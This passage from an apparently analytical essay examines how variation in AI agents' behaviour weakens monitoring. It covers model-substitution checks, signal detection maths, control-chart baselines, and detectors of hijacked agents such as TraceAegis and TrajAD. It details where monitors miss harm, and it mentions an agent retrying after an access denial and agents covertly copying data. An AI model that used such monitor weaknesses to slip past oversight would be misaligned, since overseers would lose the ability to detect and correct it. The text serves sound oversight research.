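Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that offered the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 requests at temperature zero. The scores for two of them, Groq and Silicon Flow, were consistent with what they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of these used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. An overseer can therefore use a high score to detect a difference, but must investigate further to find the cause.

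Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues that verifiers needn't tolerate rounding differences. His method requires a record of the type of hardware, the exact model, how the provider divides it among chips, the software versions and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size changes during normal use, so the extra record is one whole number per step. With this information he could reproduce the rounding exactly, so the check becomes pass or fail. He also did this without a GPU, using a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA chip, although he tested it on only one small model.

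A verifier can check a sample of the answers instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1 percent and *k* = 3,200, that is about 96 percent, however many records there are in total. Cankaya is considering agreements between rival countries to limit AI development, where neither side would accept the other's word.

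Cryptography can provide stronger guarantees, but it is still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 13-billion-parameter model produced one 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that proving the result of a standardised replay is not evidence that the original run took place.

Checks that recompute an answer need a copy of the model, which customers of closed models such as Claude don't have. These customers can only send questions and compare the answers with those from a trusted source. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, since different models tend to know different obscure facts. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests with no false alarms, and found that 7 of 28 real reseller services were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. *One Token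 Is Enough* (2026) compares how often a model gives each possible one-word answer, and needs at most a few hundred tokens.

These outside checks are much less dependable when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested substitution in 10 percent of requests, using 200 questions and keeping the false alarm rate below 10 percent. It detected the substitution between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of questions.

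## How variation in behaviour weakens detection

Overseers who know which model is running still have to tell its harmful runs from its harmless ones. According to premise 2, this takes more evidence when the system's normal behaviour varies more. Overseers can calculate how much more using signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence.

### Suspicion scores and thresholds

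Suppose a monitor reads each run and gives it a suspicion score. Harmless runs average 100 and harmful runs average 130, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the overseers. A low threshold causes many false alarms, while a high one misses many harmful runs. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of radiologists looking for tumours on a scan. One doctor may say "yes" more readily than another without being any better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

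The quantity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the scores separate the two groups, wherever the threshold is:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / standard deviation

Here d′ is 30/10, or 3. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 123.3 gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and the monitor catches 75 percent of harmful runs. Suppose the agent becomes more erratic, and the standard deviation doubles to 20 while the averages stay the same. This halves d′ to 1.5. To keep the false alarm rate at 1 percent, the overseers must raise the threshold to 146.5, which is above the average harmful score, and the monitor catches only 20 percent of harmful runs. If they leave the threshold at 123.3, the monitor catches 63 percent, but the false alarm rate rises to 12 percent.

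As Heeger points out, reducing the noise has the same effect as strengthening the signal. Halving the spread of the scores helps the monitor as much as doubling the gap between the averages.

Variation in harmless runs weakens detection the most, because it determines how high the threshold has to be. The formula for d′ assumes that both groups have the same spread, but the next table also covers cases where they differ. The false alarm rate is 1 percent in every case.

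| Standard deviation of harmless scores | Standard deviation of harmful scores | Threshold | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 123.3 | 75% |
| 10 | 20 | 123.3 | 63% |
| 20 | 20 | 146.5 | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 146.5 | 5% |

The scores of harmless runs vary partly because the agent is inconsistent, but also because tasks differ and the monitor may score the same run differently each time. When these sources are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. If the agent's inconsistency accounts for half of the original variance, doubling its standard deviation quadruples that half, and the total variance becomes 2.5 times as large. This lowers d′ from 3 to 1.9, and the monitor catches 33 percent of harmful runs, compared with 20 percent if inconsistency accounted for all of the variance. An agent that does many kinds of work may therefore be hard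 to monitor even if it never varies on any one task.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose the agent completes a million runs and 100 of them are harmful. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms. It also catches about 75 of the harmful runs if d′ is 3, but only about 20 if d′ is 1.5. Overseers who investigate every alarm therefore check about 134 runs for each harmful one in the first case, and about 490 in the second. They could lower the threshold for the erratic agent until the monitor caught 75 harmful runs, but it would then raise about 204,000 false alarms.

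People commit the base-rate fallacy when they interpret an alarm without considering how rare the event it signals is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) studies this problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each leaving traces in ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are attacks.

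Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are genuine. The detection rate affects this share much less. If a detector catches only 70 percent of attacks but has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58 percent of its alarms are still genuine. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits these systems. He also cited research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most people have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

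Overseers of AI agents may therefore need a false alarm rate far below 1 percent, and variation weakens detection more as that rate falls. The next table again covers a hypothetical million runs, 100 of them harmful.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful runs caught if d′ = 3 | Harmful runs caught if d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 1 |
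| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

In the last row, half of the alarms about the steadier agent are genuine, while the monitor would usually catch none of the erratic agent's 100 harmful runs. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, which is often a poor fit for extreme scores, so a real monitor could do much better or worse.

### Seeing a rare behaviour in tests

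Overseers also test an agent for harmful behaviour before they release it. If the agent misbehaves in a small share *p* of its runs, overseers need about 3/*p* independent runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. A one-in-1,000 behaviour therefore takes about 3,000 runs to detect with that probability. If overseers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent just under that limit would still misbehave nearly 1,000 times in a million runs.

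This calculation assumes that someone notices the misbehaviour when it happens. If overseers rely on a monitor that catches a share *c* of harmful runs, they need about 3/(*cp*) runs. For a one-in-10,000 behaviour, that means 40,000 runs with the monitor that catches 75 percent, and almost 150,000 with the one that catches 20 percent. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, they would also have to investigate about 400 false alarms in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

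Consistency saves a lot of work when overseers know which situations to test. Suppose they have a list of 50 risky situations, such as finding a password in a file. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, 50 runs are enough. If it might misbehave in only 1 percent of runs of any given situation, they need about 300 runs of each, or 15,000 in total. After engineers fix such a problem, the overseers need another 300 clean runs to be confident that the fix worked.

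Consistent behaviour helps detection much less when nobody knows which tasks lead to misbehaviour. If testers choose tasks at random, an agent that always misbehaves on one task in 1,000 is as hard to catch as one that misbehaves in one run in 1,000 on every task.

### Averaging several observations

A critic could object that noise makes detection more expensive but not impossible, because overseers can average repeated observations. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the standard deviation by √*n* and so multiplies d′ by √*n*. Four observations of the erratic agent would raise its d′ from 1.5 back to 3. Neuroscientists use the same principle when they study how groups of brain cells encode what an animal sees. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* uses a measure of information that is closely related to d′ and adds across two groups of cells when their noise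 is uncorrelated.

The objection is correct if overseers want to know what an agent tends to do and can collect four times as many runs. But averaging restores the lost separation only if the harmful behaviour occurs in all four runs. Suppose the agent sends customer data to a stranger in one run and behaves normally in the next three. Averaging the four scores halves the noise but cuts the gap between this agent's score and a normal one to a quarter of its size. This lowers d′ from 1.5 to 0.75, and the monitor catches only 6 percent of such cases at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

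A monitor that has to stop an irreversible act also can't wait for the agent to complete three more runs. It could score the same run four times, but this would average out only the variation in the monitor's scores, not the variation in the agent's behaviour.

Overseers could instead treat different steps of one run as separate observations. These are rarely independent, because a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything the agent does next. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that a model's internal state at the fourth step already helps to predict whether repeated runs of the same question will vary. With three partial runs per question, a simple classifier could tell a variable question from a stable one about 81 percent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 68 to 94 percent. This suggests that the early steps partly determine the later ones, although it doesn't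 measure the correlation between suspicion scores. Overseers could also use such predictions to save money by reserving extra runs for questions where behaviour is likely to vary.

If every pair of observations has a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them gives:

d′ of the average = d′ of one observation × √( *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) )

When the correlation between observations is 0.3, four observations raise d′ from 1.5 to 2.2, and the monitor catches 44 percent of harmful runs. Even with unlimited observations, d′ would reach only 2.7 and the monitor would catch 66 percent. The same limit helps explain a puzzle in neuroscience. According to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, single brain cells often detect a faint stimulus as well as the whole visual system does, although combining many cells should work better. One explanation is that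 the cells share some of their noise, which limits the gain from combining them.

### Variation in what the monitor reads

Variation weakens detection only if it affects the monitor's score. An agent might phrase its messages differently in every run, but this won't affect a monitor that checks only whether the agent opened files outside the project.

Even when variation affects the features a monitor reads, the monitor can sometimes cancel it out. Suppose an agent opens more files and takes more time on long tasks, but opens more files without taking much longer when it is secretly copying data. A monitor that counts only files will confuse long tasks with copying, but one that compares the number of files with the time taken can tell them apart. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a study of brain cells that represent an animal's location, gives the general rule that in a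 large group of cells, correlated noise limits the information the cells carry only if part of the noise points in the same direction as the signal. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* explains that adding more cells cannot average out this part of the noise.

Some features of agents' behaviour are much steadier than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 trajectories from six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments they passed to those tools, such as search phrases. Consistent tool use was associated with success at the task, while variation in the arguments had no clear association with it. Rabanser and colleagues found the order of actions less stable on their benchmarks, so overseers would have to check which features are steady in the work they monitor.

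The detector in *TraceAegis* (2025) checks whether stable parts of an agent's trajectory meet certain conditions. It identified abnormal behaviour better than general-purpose language models did. *TraceAegis* attributes the improvement to the stable parts, but the two approaches also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stable parts contributed.

Premise 2 therefore applies to variation in the features that a monitor needs, and overseers can't always choose steady ones, because the harm is sometimes in the details that vary. An agent may call the refund tool at the right moment in every run and still refund the wrong amount. A monitor that checked only the sequence of tools would miss the error. Rabanser and colleagues found that this kind of mistake was behind most of the remaining rule violations.

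### What experiments have tested

The size of the effect in real agents is unknown, because no published experiment appears to have varied an agent's consistency, kept the monitor the same and measured how many harmful runs the monitor caught. Researchers could test this by inserting the same harmful acts into runs of a steady and an erratic version of one agent, then comparing catch rates at equal false alarm rates. Raising the temperature would easily create the erratic version, but it might also make the agent less capable and so change the average scores as well as their spread.

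The closest experiment shows that consistency alone is not enough for detection. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested an early-stage system for checking companies' accounts. They gave it documents for 100 fictional companies, once without errors and once with one planted error, and watched it with a fixed set of simple monitors. They expected variation in the monitors' findings to distinguish the two kinds of run, but it didn't.

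The system had a fault that made it treat every document as an invoice. As a result, one monitor reported about 46 problems in every run, with a standard deviation of only 1, whether or not the documents contained a planted error. The gap between the two averages was practically zero, so d′ was too, despite the small spread. Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI. They tested only one system, and other faults may hide errors less completely.

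Another of their monitors raised one alarm in each of the 220 runs, including 20 extra error-free ones, because hidden computer files had doubled its expected document count from 10 to 20. A single investigation explained all 220 alarms, which suggests an advantage of consistency that d′ doesn't measure. An erratic agent may trigger false alarms for many reasons, and overseers would have to investigate each one.

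*DUMA-Bench* (2026) varied the randomness (temperature) of a simulated user talking to an AI agent and measured how often attacks on the agent succeeded. The success rate stayed between 27.0 and 28.4 percent at all three temperature settings, with 1,575 trials at each. The experiment did not vary the agent's own randomness or test whether a monitor would have noticed the attacks.

Other researchers have kept the behaviour fixed and run the monitor again. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), overall scores varied much less across three repeats at a temperature of 1 than they did between monitors. But a monitor's individual decisions can change even when its overall score is stable. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested detectors that screen "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. Over three repeats,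 overall accuracy was stable in 23 of 28 settings, yet two of the detectors often changed their verdicts on individual skills. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall figure, which is little help to someone deciding whether to install a particular skill.

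## Defining normal behaviour for an agent that varies

Many monitors use anomaly detection, which looks for departures from a baseline. With this method, overseers don't have to know in advance what harm will look like, but they need a usable description of normal behaviour, which is hard to write for an erratic agent.

### From a trajectory to an alarm

Engineers first choose which features of a run to measure. For a customer service agent, these might be the tools it calls, the order of the calls, the time and tokens it uses, and the customer records it opens. They then collect runs that they believe are harmless and work out the normal range of each feature. Perhaps the agent opens between one and three records in 99 percent of these runs. The monitor then measures every new run and raises an alarm when a feature is outside its normal range.

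An agent that opens 40 records in one run will trigger an alarm, but it may only be helping a customer who has 40 accounts. The alarm shows that the run is unusual, but overseers still have to find out whether it is harmful.

The order in which an agent uses its tools tends to vary more between runs than the set of tools it uses, so a baseline for the set can usually be tighter. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that use explicit signals like these from monitors that interpret the whole trajectory in light of the agent's task.

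### Shewhart's control chart

Factories faced the same problem a century ago. According to IEEE's *Control charts*, Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. It plots a measurement over time, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Every process varies a little even when it is working normally, and statisticians call this common-cause variation. Special causes add to this variation, and engineers can often trace them to an identifiable event. A Macmillan textbook gives the examples of an operator error, a jammed machine and a bad batch of raw material.

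Engineers look for a special cause when a measurement falls outside the limits. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that if the measurements of a stable process are normally distributed, only 0.27 percent fall outside the limits by chance. This reasoning depends on the process being stable, or "in control", which the trade website iSixSigma describes as meaning that past experience can be used to predict, within limits, how the process will vary. A control chart therefore requires the range of measurements to be predictable, but not each measurement.

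Suppose two agents work in an office, and the computer system counts how often it denies each of them access. Both average two denials a day, and nothing harmful happens in the first ten days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Erratic agent | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

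Charts of counts usually assume a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent events follow when they occur at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its average, λ, so the upper limit is λ + 3√λ. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) calculates a limit of 6.24 for an average of 2. The steady agent would exceed this by chance about once in 220 days.

The erratic agent exceeds it twice in ten days. Overseers could avoid these false alarms by calculating the limit from the agent's own standard deviation, which is about 3.8. The limit then rises to 13.5. (A real chart would use more than ten days of data.)

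Now suppose that each agent tries to open salary records unrelated to its work and is denied six times in one day. The steady agent's total exceeds 6.24 if it also has at least one ordinary denial, which happens on about 86 percent of days. The erratic agent's total exceeds 13.5 only if it has at least eight ordinary denials, as it did on one of the ten days.

An erratic agent can still be stable in Shewhart's sense. If its bursts of denials keep coming at about the same rate and size, the wide limit is valid but insensitive. But a limit calculated from past days doesn't apply to future ones if the bursts become common one month and vanish the next.

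Engineers can sometimes solve both problems by finding the source of the bursts. Perhaps the agent kept retrying an expired password on days 3 and 7. After fixing this fault, they can discard those two days and recalculate. The average falls to 0.25 and the Poisson limit to 1.75, so six extra denials would trigger an alarm on any day, though there would also be a false alarm about every five weeks. In this case, an ordinary reliability fix also makes the agent much easier to monitor.

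### What breaks a baseline

An agent's tasks may vary so much that a single baseline describes none of them well. Overseers can make separate baselines for different circumstances. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this idea on simulated company logs containing 39 cases of data theft. Every night, backups raised data traffic to about 30 times its daytime level. Baselines for each hour of the day found 29 of the thefts and raised no false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24 and raised ten false alarms, all caused by backups. The difference was largest for sudden spikes in copying between databases, where the hourly baselines found 7 of 14 cases and the others found 2.

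The same approach works for an agent if overseers can observe what causes the variation, such as the type of task or the size of a file. It doesn't help with variation between runs of the same task under the same conditions, because overseers have nothing left to sort the runs by. This remaining variation limits how narrow a baseline can be.

An update to an agent's model, instructions or tools can also change its normal behaviour overnight, so a detector using the old baseline flags harmless runs. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a detector that learned only from harmless computer logs and treated surprising records as suspicious. Such a detector can also flag legitimate software updates and changes in workload. In one test, so many of the harmless records were of a new kind that flagging the least surprising records would have caught more attacks than flagging the most surprising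 ones.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how new tools affect these detectors. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as a web page. The researchers trained detectors on hijacked and harmless runs, then hid the names of some tools during testing, as if the agent had acquired new ones. One detector flagged 19 percent of harmless runs when it recognised every tool and 66 percent when it recognised none. For another, the figure rose from 4.5 to 74 percent. Engineers can, however, prepare a detector for some kinds of change. When the researchers also hid some names at random during training, the second detector's false alarm rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

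Gradual change causes the opposite problem, because a baseline that overseers keep updating will absorb it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because the behaviour becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the steady agent averages 2 denials a day in the first month, and the average rises by one each month to reach 5 in the fourth. If overseers recalculate the limit each month from the previous month's average, the limit in the fourth month is 10, and the agent exceeds it only about once in 70 days. With the original limit of 6.24, the agent would trigger an alarm about every four days.

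Overseers can also look for patterns within the limits. In an example from NIST, 25 points above the average followed by 5 below it suggest that something has changed, even if no point is outside the limits. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that an agent's powers can grow as it gains access to more tools, without anyone reassessing whether it still needs them. A daily alarm is unlikely to reveal this growth because the change on any one day is small. To catch it, overseers could keep the original baseline for comparison and require a person to approve each new one.

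The data behind the baseline may also contain harmful runs that nobody noticed. If 29 days average two denials and one day has 30, the overall average is 2.9 and the limit rises from 6.2 to 8.1. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) compared detectors on seven sets of logs. Removing anomalies from the training data helped supervised detectors but not unsupervised ones, which learn without labelled examples. Earlier evidence had suggested that clean data would help both. The logs came from ordinary software, so the result may not carry over to agents.

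### The precedent of network traffic

Security researchers have tried for decades to build systems that detect attacks on computer networks by learning what normal traffic looks like. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few of these systems were used in practice, although machine learning had succeeded in areas such as spam filtering. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic. It has to treat everything else as suspicious, which makes sense only if the examples cover nearly all normal traffic.

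Network traffic rarely meets that condition. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change greatly within seconds or hours, even on one network. Averages over longer periods are steadier but can hide a brief attack. Sommer and Paxson also pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the shortage of good data for training and testing, and the gap between finding something unusual and knowing what it means. They advised researchers to look for specific kinds of attack in a well-understood setting rather than for anything abnormal.

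False alarms are still a problem. *ProvAgent* (2026) compared several detectors that analyse activity on individual computers. Four found some of the anomalies but raised an "overwhelming number of false positives", while a fifth was so strict that it missed nearly every attack. The comparison isn't independent, because *ProvAgent* also presents a competing detector, which did better in these tests.

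Anomaly detection is easier for agents than for networks in some ways. An agent usually has a written task, so overseers can compare its actions with what it was asked to do. Its harness can record every tool call. Engineers can also run an agent hundreds of times on one task to learn its normal range, whereas they cannot repeat a network's past traffic. Most importantly, they can reduce the variation by fixing faults, limiting the available tools or prescribing the order of the main steps. A network operator has much less influence over what thousands of users do. However, an update can change every copy of an agent at once, and agents that accept any kind of request may vary as much as a network does.

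### TraceAegis: learning the stable parts

*TraceAegis*, a detector from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, is meant for agents that do fairly regular work. One of its test cases is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up a list of symptoms, asks for a recommended department and retrieves that department's checklist. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may retrieve the two checklists in either order.

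A baseline of complete sequences would have to include both orders. TraceAegis instead arranges tools in levels by their positions in past runs and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each run into shorter units. The run above becomes one path from the symptoms to orthopaedics and another from the symptoms to psychiatry, so the order of the two departments no longer matters.

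A language model then works out the conditions for each unit. If past runs sent patients with knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, the rule for orthopaedics lists both. TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's units have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check and should fail the second.

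The researchers tested TraceAegis with several language models and also asked each model to find the anomalies without TraceAegis. The next table shows the results for the hospital agent with two of the models, including results for versions of TraceAegis with one part removed. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and are out of 300 anomalous and 300 harmless runs.

| Version | Anomalies caught (DeepSeek-V3) | Harmless runs flagged (DeepSeek-V3) | Anomalies caught (GPT-OSS-120B) | Harmless runs flagged (GPT-OSS-120B) |
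|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 233 | 15 | 233 | 6 |
| TraceAegis | 289 | 10 | 291 | 23 |
| TraceAegis without splitting | 271 | 146 | 173 | 221 |
| TraceAegis without conditions | 275 | 31 | 276 | 43 |

Splitting the runs greatly reduced false alarms. Without it, TraceAegis flagged about half of the harmless runs with one language model and nearly three-quarters with the other. The runs and language models were the same with and without splitting, so the difference came from how the detector described normal behaviour. This supports the view that harmless variation weakens detection unless the monitor can account for it, although the experiment changed the detector and not the agent's consistency. Splitting also let the language model write simpler rules. Without it, one rule mixed together visits to three different departments.

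Even the best version flagged 10 of 300 harmless runs (about 3 percent), which is far too many if harmful runs are rare. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught more anomalies than the model did alone but also raised almost four times as many false alarms.

The tests were favourable to this kind of detector because the harmless runs came from agents that follow a fixed workflow and the researchers constructed the anomalies. They also planted 140 anomalies in the workflow of an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws. TraceAegis detected 132 of these, but the researchers reported no false alarm rate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so someone has to prepare new templates for every new type of agent.

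TraceAegis could also be sensitive to harmful runs in its training data. By design, new runs can add relationships between tools to the baseline but never remove them. A harmful sequence that enters the baseline is therefore treated as normal behaviour until someone rebuilds it.

### TrajAD: learning from damaged runs

A detector can also learn what errors look like across many agents, rather than one agent's habits. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 34,436 successful trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. It damaged one step in each, for example by inserting a faulty argument, a pointless loop or a signal that the task was already complete. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had continued from there. This produced 31,742 usable damaged runs, each paired with its original and labelled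 with the step where the error was inserted. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled location 94.5 percent of the time.

The researchers used these pairs to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with models without this training on runs kept out of the training data. The F1 score in the table combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its verdicts that are correct, averaged over normal and damaged runs. For the last column, a model had to identify the first faulty step and roughly describe the error.

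| Model | Anomalies caught | F1 score | Error correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are poor at this task whatever their size. But the largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models companies would use as monitors in late 2026.

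TrajAD did transfer to a new type of task. A version trained without simulated physical tasks scored 83.1 percent on them, almost as high as the 83.8 percent for a version trained on all five task types. It was clearly worse at locating the error, scoring 38.3 percent compared with 52.5 percent.

This approach depends less on how consistent a particular agent is, because a pointless loop is an error even if the agent often gets stuck in one. However, the training errors are ordinary mistakes, not attacks or deliberate harm. A language model also wrote the part after the error in every damaged run, so TrajAD may have learned partly to recognise that model's style. The test on new tasks doesn't rule this out, because it used damaged runs made in the same way.

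### Artificial anomalies and real traffic

Abbasi and colleagues found evidence of this kind of problem in AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial agent runs. A simple word-counting detector separated hijacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly because different types of run came from different templates. For example, the number "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the ordinary harmless runs but only 5 percent of the hijacked ones.

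They then applied detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs of five well-known models on another benchmark, AgentDojo, and none did better than chance. When trained on AgentDojo itself, the same designs ranked a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one with a probability between 0.74 and almost 1. The researchers mostly tested their own detectors, so the result doesn't prove that TraceAegis or TrajAD would fail on other data. TraceAegis is in any case supposed to learn from the agent it will monitor.

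One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks without training on either. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, so it needs no baseline. On AgentDojo, it had a 0.93 probability of ranking a hijacked run as more suspicious than a harmless one. But its false alarm rate depended heavily on the model and the data. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4 percent of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31 percent on AgentDrift, where some of the harmless runs were designed to be hard to classify.

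The researchers also reviewed eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied this proportion. Training on artificial data can also cause many false alarms. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection*, an earlier detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces flagged 66.7 percent of harmless traces.

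Records of real use could provide better tests. *TraceDance* (2026) takes a developer's plain-language description of an unwanted behaviour, searches real deployment records for examples, and turns them into tests for agents. On average, models passed 67.9 percent of tests that required a correctly formed tool call but only 8.1 percent of those that required a check before proceeding. TraceDance tests agents, but its examples could also replace some of the artificial anomalies used to test detectors.

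### Rules that need no baseline

A critic could reply that overseers don't need to know what is normal for an agent if they can decide what it may do. A rule can forbid an agent to open files outside its project or to refund more than 100 dollars. Such rules apply from the first run, however erratic the agent is, and software can enforce them before any damage occurs. People can also understand why a rule set off an alarm. Quality engineers make a similar distinction, since a stable process can still make parts of the wrong size. John Lawson's 2021 textbook, in an extract published by Taylor & Francis, explains that control limits come from observed data, while specification limits come from a designer or someone else who knows what customers need.

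This argument is correct for harms that people can foresee and describe precisely. An overseer shouldn't wait for an unusual pattern before stopping an agent from deleting backups. Baselines can't replace written limits either. As Arora put it, "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," and if an agent does something unacceptable every day, its baseline will include that behaviour as normal.

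But rules cover only the harms someone thought of, and an agent can cause harm with tools it has permission to use. A customer service agent needs to read customers' records and send emails. Both actions are legitimate, but together they let the agent email one customer's records to another. Arora lists the use of authorised tools for unintended purposes among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss. A rule could forbid this particular mistake, but there are many others like it. A baseline might show that the agent had never before emailed a customer's records to anyone else.

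Rules and baselines also work together. A rule denies the office agents access to certain records, and the control chart shows when there are unusually many denials. Arora argues that it should be a warning sign when an agent tries another route after a denial, as an OpenAI agent did with Australia's Medicare website. Overseers could use a fixed rule to flag every such attempt, but an erratic agent that often retries things for harmless reasons would trigger it constantly.

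Predictability helps engineers write access rules. To give an agent only the access it needs, they have to know which tools and files its work normally requires. If an agent does the same job with 5 tools in one run and 12 different ones in the next, engineers must either allow all 17 or interrupt legitimate work.

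## How reliable a monitoring model has to be

Overseers who use a trusted monitor usually accept a weaker model so that they can trust it, so any claim that the arrangement is safe depends on an estimate of how much harm the monitor catches. A good estimate requires many examples. If a monitor catches all 11 harmful transcripts in a test, its true catch rate could still be as low as 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, overseers need to test it on about 300 harmful transcripts without a miss.

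Most of the evidence about monitoring models comes from research on LLM judges, language models that grade other models' work. A judge does much the same job as a monitor, but gives a grade instead of raising an alarm.

### Five requirements

A fully reliable monitor would meet five requirements:

1. It gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same transcript.
2. The verdict is right.
3. The verdict doesn't depend on wording, layout or length when the agent's behaviour is the same.
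4. Overseers can use its stated confidence to decide which verdicts to check.
5. Its errors are independent of other monitors' errors, so that a second monitor catches much of what it misses.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a similar list but adds auditability, which includes recording whether the software could read the judge's answer or had to use a default. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with people's only if the judge first gives consistent ratings under different wordings of its instructions.

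### Reading the same transcript three times

Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of harmful transcripts and flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and its errors are independent from one reading to the next. Overseers have it read every transcript three times and investigate if any reading flags it. A harmful transcript escapes only if all three readings miss it, so the catch rate rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. The false alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

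A second monitor has the same rates but always makes the same mistakes. It misses the same fifth of harmful transcripts every time, so reading the transcripts again doesn't catch any more of them.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Independent errors: harmful caught | Independent errors: harmless flagged | Fixed errors: harmful caught | Fixed errors: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 80% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
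| Any of three readings | 99.2% | 3% | 80% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% | 80% | 1% |

When harm is rare, the last rule may be the most useful, because it improves both rates at once.

Real monitors are likely to fall between these extremes. A monitor might always catch 70 percent of harmful transcripts, never catch 10 percent, and catch the remaining 20 percent half the time. A single reading would catch 80 percent, three readings would catch 87.5 percent, and no number of readings would catch more than 90 percent. Overseers who know only the 80 percent figure can't tell which kind of monitor they have, so they need to have it read some transcripts more than once to find out.

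Making a monitor perfectly repeatable is therefore not enough. Repeatability does help in one way, because the monitor's blind spots don't change while overseers study them. If overseers discover that the monitor always misses altered refund amounts, they can write a separate check for those.

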